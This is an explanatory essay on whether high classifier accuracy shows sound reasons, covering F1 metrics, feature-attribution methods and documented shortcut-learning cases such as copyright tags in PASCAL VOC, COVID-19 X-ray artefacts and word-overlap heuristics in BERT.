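# Accuracy and attribution quality: whether correct classifications rest on sound reasons

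## Classifiers, their scores, feature attributions and the argument to be tested

Clever Hans was a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans seemed able to count, add, read and name the date, and gave his answers by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen people examined him in 1904 and found no tricks. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained Hans's performance in *Clever Hans* (1907). Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 when nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no person knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the questioners repeated the sums knowing the totals.

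Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. He was responding to head movements that questioners made without meaning to. They leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up a little when the taps reached the right number, which stopped it. Earlier observers had tried a padded bolster and smaller blinders, which Hans could sometimes see past, and some of them had concluded that he needed no visual signs.

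Hans's answers were right for a reason that had nothing to do with arithmetic. Computer programs that sort inputs into categories can succeed in the same way, and machine-learning researchers have named the effect after him. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined systems for image recognition and arcade games, and *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025) extends the idea to models that learn without labels. The problem matters most where people trust a program because of its score. A hospital that buys a tumour classifier with 95% accuracy will usually assume that the program responds to tumours. Researchers can test whether the score supports that assumption, and whether the reasons behind a program's classifications look better to an expert when its score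 is higher.

### Classifiers and held-out test sets

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a scan, an email or a row of a table, and returns one label from a fixed list. The input's features are the pixels, words or columns that make it up, along with any patterns the program builds from them. Developers give the program, or model, many examples with known labels and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. They do not write the rule that connects features to labels themselves.

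A model can match its training examples simply by storing them, so developers test it on cases kept out of training, called a held-out test set. These cases usually come from the same source as the training data. For *Habitat Classification from Ground-Level Imagery Using Deep Neural Networks*, Shi, Norton and colleagues (2025) used 5,598 photographs from the UK Countryside Survey, which field surveyors had labelled with habitat types such as acid grassland or bracken. They trained on 4,200 and tested on the other 1,398, keeping the habitats in about the same proportions in both sets.

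Their test photographs were new to the model, but they came from the same survey as the training photographs, and the surveyors had followed the same instructions, including one to show plot markers in the foreground. A good score on such a set is evidence that the model did more than memorise single images, but the model could still be relying on something that runs through the whole collection. Similarly, every new sum that von Osten gave Hans was a held-out case, but the cues from von Osten's head were present each time.

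### Accuracy and the F1 scores

Scoring a classifier takes two steps, as Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, sets out. The evaluator counts how often each predicted label goes with each true label, which gives a table known as the confusion matrix, and then reduces the table to a single number. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 cases, 900 of class A and 100 of class B, and that a model gets 880 of the A cases and 40 of the B cases right:

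| | Truly A | Truly B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's label is A | 880 | 60 | 940 |
| Model's label is B | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of test cases that get the right label, so here it is 920/1,000 = 0.92. The other scores start from one class at a time. The precision of class A is the share of cases labelled A that truly are A, 880/940 = 0.936. Its recall is the share of true A cases that the model labels A, 880/900 = 0.978. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, a kind of average that leans towards the lower of the two:

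$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{\text{labelled} + \text{true}}$$

For class A, F1 is 1,760/1,840 = 0.957. For class B, precision is 40/60 = 0.667, recall is 40/100 = 0.40, and F1 is 80/160 = 0.50.

Macro F1 is the plain average of the class scores, which gives 0.728. Opitz warns that a second formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, is also called macro F1 and would give 0.741 here. Weighted F1 weights each class score by the class's share of the test cases, which gives 0.9 × 0.957 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.911. The model misses six in ten of the B cases, which lowers macro F1 considerably but leaves weighted F1 within 0.01 of accuracy.

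The closeness has a simple source. Write $n_i$ for the number of test cases in class $i$, $c_i$ for the number that the model gets right, and $N$ for the size of the test set. If one weights recall by class size, the class sizes cancel:

$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N} \cdot \frac{c_i}{n_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i = \text{accuracy}$$

In the example, 0.9 × 0.978 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.92. Weighted F1 replaces each class's recall in this sum with its F1, so it can differ from accuracy only as far as F1 differs from recall. In practice the gap is often small. Shi and colleagues report both scores for nine models, and weighted F1 is between 0.9 and 2.2 percentage points below accuracy for all nine. Opitz proves that weighted F1 is not monotone. If a model predicts a rare class far too often, one more correct answer in that class can lower the score.

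For comparison, a program that ignores its input and labels everything A has an accuracy of 0.90, a weighted F1 of 0.853 and a macro F1 of 0.474. Macro F1 is low because the program misses every case of class B. But all scores of this kind are calculated from the confusion matrix, which contains only counts of pairs of true and predicted labels. If two models agree on the label of every test case, they have the same accuracy and F1 scores, even if one responds to the tumour in a scan and the other to the make of the scanner.

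A high average also shows something different from a single right answer. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. One right answer may be luck, since the program that labels everything A is right 900 times. A score well above that program's over many cases makes luck an implausible explanation. It does not show that any given answer rests on a good reason, because the 920 right answers may rest on several different rules, some sound and some not.

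### How five attribution methods work

Researchers use feature attributions to find out which features a model responded to, because the score doesn't show this. A feature attribution assigns each part of an input a number meant to measure how much that part contributed to the prediction. For images, people usually view these numbers as a heatmap over the picture.

Gradient saliency, the oldest of the common methods, measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. For a linear model, this is the pixel's weight. A deep network is far from linear, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates the score of class $c$ near a given image $I_0$ by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial I$ at $I_0$. A pixel's attribution is the size of its derivative, or the largest size across the channels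 if the pixel has three colour channels. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives, so the method needs very little compute.

Gradients go wrong where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only input there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

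$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They also prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that uniqueness results of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the user still has to make assumptions.

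Grad-CAM works on the inside of a convolutional network, the kind of image model that passes a picture through successive layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in a layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing where in the picture its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most abstract but still have a position. They compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every map and average it over each map, which gives one weight per map. Then they add the maps together in proportion to their weights and set negative totals to zero:

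$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $\alpha^c_k$ is its weight for class $c$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting Grad-CAM heatmap has only as many cells as each feature map, 14 by 14 for some well-known networks, so it is blurry when software stretches it to the size of the picture. Because of the ReLU, it also leaves out whatever counted against the class.

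LIME treats the model as a black box. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the linear model to a few parts so that a person can read it. In their example of a flu diagnosis, "sneeze" and "headache" count for the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it. They also note that if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph as retro, removing patches will not reveal the rule, because every patch has the tone.

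SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average output when it knows none of the features and reveal the features one by one, crediting each with the change in expected output that it brings. When features interact, the credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. If $F$ is the set of features and $f_S(x)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, then feature $i$ receives

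$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\big)$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. For other models, the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so practical versions of SHAP rely on sampling or regression, often assuming that the features are independent.

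These methods can give different attributions for the same model even when each is calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from baseline to input. Shapley methods average over the orders in which the features can be switched from their baseline values to their input values. They give each feature half the credit, because the output rises above zero only when the last feature is switched, and each feature is last in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

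### Faithfulness and plausibility

People evaluate attributions by their faithfulness, which is how well they reflect what the model used, and by their plausibility, which is how well they agree with what people, often experts, think should matter. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the judge sees a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program reached its prediction, which may leave the judge worse off than having no explanation.

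Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could judge when to believe the model by whether the highlights looked sensible, but they would learn nothing about the model's reasons. So even if accurate predictions do come with attributions that experts like, that pattern alone cannot establish that the predictions rest on what the experts see.

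### The argument

A sound reason, for present purposes, is one where the model's label depends on features that bear on the true label and would go on doing so in the setting of use. Many people who report a high score next to a few heatmaps rely, mostly without saying so, on an argument that accurate models have sound reasons and that the heatmaps will show it. Written out, it has three premises:

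1. A classifier with a high held-out score uses features that make the labels right.
2. Its attributions show the features it uses.
3. Experts can recognise the right features.

So accurate models will have attributions that experts judge good.

The argument is attractive because each step has some merit. A model that scores far above the program that labels everything A must be getting information about the label from somewhere, and in a set of tumour scans the tumour is the obvious source. Attribution methods compute their numbers from the model itself or from its responses to altered inputs. Radiologists know what a tumour looks like. The conclusion also has some direct support. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM explanations helped untrained people identify the stronger of two networks even when both had made the same predictions.

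The argument has a problem because the phrase "features that make the labels right" has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading covers any features that go with the labels in this dataset. A high score then supports the premise almost by definition, but Hans also meets this standard, since the questioner's head movement did make his answers right. The strong reading covers only core features, which bear on the label in every setting of interest. The argument needs this reading, because core features are what a radiologist knows about and would look for in a heatmap. If the test set comes from the same source as the training data, a held-out score supports only the weak reading. A model that gets its score from an association peculiar to that source is taking a shortcut.

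Attributions show which features a classifier uses only if they are faithful, and researchers have to check this for each method. Relying on experts to judge those features is also a problem, because a feature may predict the label well even if no expert has thought of it. Sundararajan and colleagues mention this when they discuss scoring heatmaps by how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. In one of their examples, a picture of a cabbage butterfly, part of the attribution falls on the leaf. Strict scoring would penalize the heatmap for this, even though leaves may well be useful evidence for that butterfly.

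Shi and colleagues come close to asserting the conclusion in their study of habitats. Their best transformer labelled 70.0% of the test photographs correctly in the first comparison, against 65.6% for an older convolutional network. In the published Grad-CAM heatmaps, the transformer's attribution covers the vegetation and mostly avoids the surveyors and their equipment, while the older network's attribution sometimes falls on them. Shi and colleagues treat the higher score and the more sensible heatmaps as parts of the same advantage. However, they show only a handful of photographs, and one of those has a broad, sensible-looking heatmap but the wrong label.

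### A brain tumour classifier

Das, Uddin and colleagues (2026) make the inference explicitly in *Explainable and CPU-Efficient Brain Tumor Classification from MRI Using Two-Phase EfficientNetB3 Fine-Tuning*. They took a convolutional network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further to sort brain MRI scans into glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. They used a public dataset of 7,200 images from Kaggle and tested on 1,600 of them, 400 from each class. Accuracy was 90.62% and macro F1 was 0.904, the same as weighted F1 because the classes are equal in size. They also show a Grad-CAM heatmap for one correctly labelled scan from each class. The glioma map covers the tumour mass, the meningioma map centres on where the tumour attaches to the membrane around the brain, and the pituitary map centres on the bony hollow that holds the gland. The map for the healthy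 brain has no centre. They conclude that the model has learned "clinically meaningful, anatomically grounded representations rather than spurious artifacts".

Four images are weak evidence for that. The model labelled 1,450 test scans correctly and 150 incorrectly, including 30 gliomas that it labelled as healthy, and Das and colleagues show no maps for the errors. They do not report that a radiologist marked the tumours or rated the maps. The maps are also very coarse. With input images of 224 by 224 pixels, the network's last layer has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering a square 32 pixels wide, so a bright patch near the pituitary gland shows little about which details in that area mattered. The map for the healthy brain is the weakest evidence of the four, because a model that responded to the contrast or sharpness of the whole picture could also produce the even spread that Das and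 colleagues interpret as the correct sign of an absent tumour.

That possibility is serious for this dataset, which merges three older collections. According to *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), nobody has published how those collections assigned their labels or what qualifications the readers of the scans had. Almost all the images without a tumour come from one of the three. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model on facts about the image files that contain no anatomy, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the average of the two recalls) of 0.959, about as well as some of the neural networks they trained on the images themselves. This does not prove that any of the networks uses this shortcut,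 because networks do not see file sizes. But it shows how closely the source of an image goes with its label, and the pixels also carry traces of the source. In the results of Das and colleagues, "no tumour" has the highest F1 of the four classes, 0.951.

The test set has another weakness. Vangala and colleagues found that 28.8% of the dataset's official test images have near-duplicates in the official training images. Das and colleagues describe their test set as independent, but it is exactly the same size as the official one, so it is probably the same set. Removing the near-duplicates hardly changed balanced accuracy in Vangala and colleagues' study, although one would expect duplicates to inflate scores. They warn that a stable score does not prove that a dataset is sound. In Asare's (2026) *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, scores on a closely related version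 of the data did fall, from about 95% to about 91%. Asare had also removed scans of patients who appeared in the training data, which may explain the different result.

Asare's study comes closest to repeating the work of Das and colleagues with the missing checks added. Six networks reached accuracies between 94.5% and 95.6% on the usual test set, and the differences were not statistically significant. On 1,675 scans from a separately published collection, from which Asare had removed duplicates of the training images, their accuracies ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%. Asare also compared the networks' attribution maps, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LIME, with masks in which experts had marked the tumour's pixels. The maps located the tumours poorly, but they changed when Asare scrambled the networks' weights, so they were not merely tracing the outlines of the picture. Either the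 networks used more than the tumour, or the maps put the evidence in the wrong place, and an accuracy of 95% is compatible with both.

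## How a high score can come from the wrong features

The argument's first premise is that a classifier with a high held-out score uses the features that make the labels right. If those must be core features, the premise fails whenever the data contain other features that are easier to learn or predict the label more reliably, but that will not predict it elsewhere. Such features are common, and a model that uses them can score higher than one that does not.

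### Spurious correlations, shortcuts, confounders and data leakage

A spurious correlation is a property of the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses the example of a program that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background correlates with the label, but a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. This correlation exists in nature, while others come from how people collect data, for instance if only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

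A network that labels every bird in front of water a waterbird has learned a shortcut. Another network could learn from the same photographs to respond to bills and feet, so finding a spurious correlation in a dataset does not prove that a given model relies on it.

A confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlate. A bird's build and abilities influence both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so they confound the relationship between background and label. Many machine-learning papers call the background itself the confounder, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* advises against this.

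Data leakage happens when a model learns from information that it won't have in use. For example, a model trained to predict yearly salaries from a table that includes monthly salaries will score almost perfectly but be useless without the monthly figures. Leakage also happens when the training set contains near-duplicates of test images, as in the brain tumour dataset. A shortcut differs from leakage in that the feature the model relies on is often still present in use but no longer correlates with the label.

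### An example with two cues

Suppose that a model has to tell from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia, and that half of the patients do. It has two yes/no cues. One is a shadow on the lung, the core cue, which agrees with the true label in 85% of cases everywhere. The other is a marker that one hospital's staff put on their films. That hospital treats most of the pneumonia patients in the dataset, so the marker agrees with the label in 95% of the training and test cases. In use it agrees in 50%, which is chance. For a given label, the two cues err independently. Out of 10,000 test cases, one would then expect these numbers:

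| | Marker right | Marker wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow right | 8,075 | 425 | 8,500 |
| Shadow wrong | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The cues agree with each other in 8,150 cases, and there a model can do no better than give the label they agree on. They disagree in 1,850 cases, and the marker is right in 1,425 of those, or 77%. So the most accurate rule follows the marker when the cues disagree. When they agree, following both is the same as following the marker. The best rule on the test set therefore ignores the shadow altogether:

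| Rule | Accuracy on the test set | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the marker | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the shadow | 85% | 85% |

In this example, a developer who picks the model with the higher test score gets the one that does no better than chance in use. The example is simple but realistic. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that could identify the hospital system an X-ray came from almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan. The classifier could make reasonably good predictions by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, but it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

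A model that outputs probabilities should still use both cues. It does best by adding their log-odds, which are ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the shadow and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the marker, each counted as positive if the cue points to pneumonia and negative otherwise. If both cues point to pneumonia, the sum is 4.68, a probability of 99.1%. If only the marker does, the sum is 1.21, a probability of 77.0%. The shadow changes the model's confidence but never its label, because 1.73 is less than 2.94. In use, this model would have an average confidence of 88% and be right half the time.

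More core evidence helps, but only partly. Suppose there are three independent core cues, each right in 85% of cases. All three together (5.20) now outweigh the marker, so the best rule on the test set follows the marker unless all three contradict it. This rule's accuracy is 97.8% on the test set and 80.5% in use. A majority vote of the three core cues would be right in 93.9% of cases in both settings, so it would still score lower on the test set but do better in use.

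### Why training finds shortcuts

Developers train most classifiers by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln *p* over the training cases, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true label. It depends only on *p*, not on which features produced it. In the two-cue example, the lowest average loss is 0.423 for a model that uses only the shadow, 0.199 for one that uses only the marker, and 0.142 for one that weights both as above. Training therefore leads the model to rely on the marker, and because the test cases come from the same source, relying on it also raises the test score.

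Models also take shortcuts that are no more accurate than the core feature. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two, so shape and location both gave the right label every time. So did the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but it had learned location, so it fell to chance when the objects changed places. Shape predicted the training labels no better than location or pixel count did, although most people would call it the intended solution.

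Which of several equally accurate rules a network learns depends partly on how easy each one is to learn. Geirhos and colleagues trace this to the network's architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. A convolutional network, for example, could not have learned the location shortcut, because it is designed to respond to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern appears. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, tends to find simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. Cross-entropy loss adds to this effect because each case pushes the model's output in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. Once a simple rule gets most cases right with high confidence, there is little pressure to learn anything else.

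The few training cases that contradict the shortcut still have a high loss. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a network with very many parameters can memorise these cases instead of learning the core feature. It also reports that shortcuts are more likely when the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, as in the two-cue example.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In their scheme, only some of the rules that fit the training data also work on new cases from the same source, and only some of those, the intended solutions, also work on systematically different data. Adding more cases from the same source to a held-out test set does not help to tell a shortcut from the intended solution.

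### Horses with source tags

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found a shortcut in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They examined a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of an image with statistics. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the true horse pictures above the rest, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the deep network.

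The deep network's attribution heatmaps covered the horse and rider, while the older model's often highlighted a lower corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Nobody had reported these tags for almost a decade. In the examples shown, removing the tag from a horse picture made the older model miss the horse, and adding the tag to a picture of a sports car made it detect a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output.

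The tag cannot explain the whole score, since four in five horse pictures do not have it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the older model's heatmaps by similarity, they found that it also relied on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping, and in some pictures on the horse and rider. Its score therefore reflected both sound and unsound rules. They grouped the deep network's heatmaps in the same way and found that it used shortcuts too, recognising some aeroplanes by the strips of plain blue that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square.

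### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these groups took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources was perfectly correlated with the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks to find out which image features they responded to.

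The researchers copied the usual design by combining 408 positive X-rays, which others had collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They built a second dataset of 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from one region of Spain. Networks trained on either dataset did well on held-out images from that dataset and much worse on images from the other. Those trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance. Those trained on the Spanish dataset also had a large gap between the two results, even though its images came from the same region and research team.

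A drop like this does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, because the task itself may have changed. Images in scientific publications are more likely to show clear signs of disease, whereas a Spanish patient could count as positive based on a laboratory test alone. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting only the patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained, as it did when they used simpler models.

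They then edited the images. Chest X-rays usually carry a letter marking the patient's left or right side, and the style of the letter differed between the sources. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image divided the network's odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by about 280 and multiplied the odds for the negative image by about a million. Few or none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top edge, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from single images, but they show directly that the output depended on features with no medical meaning. DeGrave and colleagues concluded from these results and the external tests that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

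The damage to patients was probably small. DeGrave said in a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was likely to be rare or nonexistent, although several hospitals had apparently installed one called COVID-Net. The shortcuts depended on who had assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images, and found them only in COVIDx, an early open collection by computer scientists. Medical professionals had curated the other three.

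### Sentences with overlapping words

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of telling whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by using the meaning of the sentences, or by answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. The word-matching method would also give "yes" for "The actor was paid by the judge", which the first sentence does not imply.

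In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that supported this word-overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates to make a test set called HANS, which checks whether models use the rule or either of two narrower versions of it. The first version is that a sentence implies any unbroken string of words within it, and the second is that it implies any complete phrase or clause within it. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half.

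BERT, one of the best language models of the time, had an accuracy of 84% on the ordinary MNLI test set. On HANS it scored as follows:

| Rule | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken string of words | 99% | 4% |
| Complete phrase or clause | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% in every cell. If odd sentences merely made BERT's answers unreliable, its accuracy would be near 50% in both columns. Its accuracy is instead far below 50% in one column and near 100% in the other, which is good evidence that it followed something like these rules. Three other models did even worse in most of the hard cases.

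HANS consists of artificial sentences, some of them awkward, and a critic could fairly attribute BERT's errors on it to rare constructions that the training set hardly covers. When McCoy and colleagues added examples of all the HANS templates to the training data, BERT got practically every HANS case right, so its design did not prevent it from learning the distinctions. But it would have been wrong to conclude from BERT's original 84% on MNLI that it worked out who did what to whom.

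### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Many classifiers now start from a large model that has already learned general-purpose features from a huge collection of data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2025 paper on models that learn without labels, found that this pretraining can introduce its own shortcuts, although one might hope it would make a model depend less on the quirks of a small dataset.

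A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and their captions, had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. The negative test images came from two sources. The classifier labelled all the images from the larger source correctly, but it labelled 40% of those from the other as COVID-19, and its balanced accuracy on that source was 75.2%. An attribution method for pairs of images showed that PubMedCLIP rated COVID-19 X-rays as similar because they had similar text printed on them. This is a plausible result of its training, since text in a picture helps a model match the picture to its caption.

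The same weakness turned up in CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP derives. Kauffmann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features of several pretrained models to tell eight kinds of truck apart, and then pasted a logo into every test image so that logos no longer went with any class:

| Model | Original test images | With a logo in every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
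| Network pretrained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |

CLIP had the highest score on the original images and relied on logos the most. When logos were added, it scored lower than the network pretrained with labels. After Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy was 85.2% on the original images and 85.0% with logos. CLIP could therefore have had the same score on the original images without the shortcut, so a user could not tell from that score which version they had.

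In their third example, on factory inspection, a simple detector of defective products had an F1 score of 0.92. When they shrank the photographs with a better algorithm that left less fine-grained noise, the score fell to 0.80 and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its performance dropped because it had relied partly on the noise.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied how a shortcut works inside a language model. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews, they inserted the name of either a "good" actor, who appeared only in positive reviews, or a "bad" actor, who appeared only in negative ones. On test reviews with their original names, the model's accuracy was 84% for positive reviews and 70% for negative ones. Accuracy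 fell to 54% on positive reviews with the "bad" actor's name inserted, and to 33% on negative reviews with the "good" actor's name inserted.

The researchers then copied internal signals from one run of the model into another to see which parts produced the effect. A few attention heads in the last layers mattered most. Attention heads are components that move information from one word's position to another, and these ones picked up the actor's name and pushed the output towards a label, regardless of the rest of the review. Misleading names had lowered accuracy by an average of about 30 points. Switching these heads off reduced that loss to 6 points and barely changed accuracy on the original reviews.

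The study by Eshuijs and colleagues shows that a strong shortcut can be nearly invisible in an average score. The names changed GPT-2's label for a large share of the reviews that contained them, but they would barely affect the average score on a test set where they were as rare as in the training set. The study does not show how common such shortcuts are, because the researchers planted this one themselves and GPT-2 is far smaller than current models.

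### Whether varied tests restore the inference

Researchers exposed most of these shortcuts because the models failed when the data changed. A defender of the first premise can therefore argue that if a model stays accurate across hospitals, scanners, backgrounds and sentence types, its score should be good evidence of sound reasons. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests on systematically different data, usually called out-of-distribution tests, as standard practice.

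One such test needs no new data. The evaluator divides the test cases into groups by label and by the suspected spurious feature, and reports the accuracy in the worst group. In the two-cue example, the rule that follows the marker is wrong in every case where the marker disagrees with the label, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% on the same test set that gave it 95% overall. The rule that follows the shadow scores 85% in every group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to classifiers of waterbirds and landbirds. One network had an average accuracy of 97.3% but got only 60.0% right in its worst group.

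Worst-group accuracy is a much better guide than average accuracy, but the evaluator must know which feature to suspect and must label every test case for it. Kauffmann and colleagues could split their COVID-19 results because they knew where each image came from. Nobody would have computed a worst-group score for horse images without copyright tags before noticing the tags. The groups that matter can also be very small, which makes their measured accuracy uncertain.

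Relying on ordinary accuracy would be easier, and reasonable if models that do better on the usual test set also do better elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that they often do. They plotted many models' accuracy on data like the training data against their accuracy on shifted data, such as newly collected photographs of the same categories. In many cases, the points lay close to a straight line after the axes were rescaled. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, but the order of the models was much the same. The relation was weak, however, for some artificial image distortions and for a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models that did better on the usual test did worse on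 the shifted one. They argue that earlier studies could miss such cases by comparing too narrow a selection of models.

The two-cue example shows how both patterns can arise. Suppose that models differ in the share *q* of cases in which they follow the marker, and follow the shadow in the rest. Then

$$\text{test accuracy} = 0.85 + 0.10q, \qquad \text{accuracy in use} = 0.85 - 0.35q$$

and each point gained on the test set costs 3.5 points in use. If instead all the models follow the shadow and differ only in how reliably they detect it, the two accuracies are equal and rise together. So a rising line is what one would expect when models use similar features with different skill, and a falling line when they differ in how far they rely on a shortcut. A user who has only the test scores cannot tell which applies.

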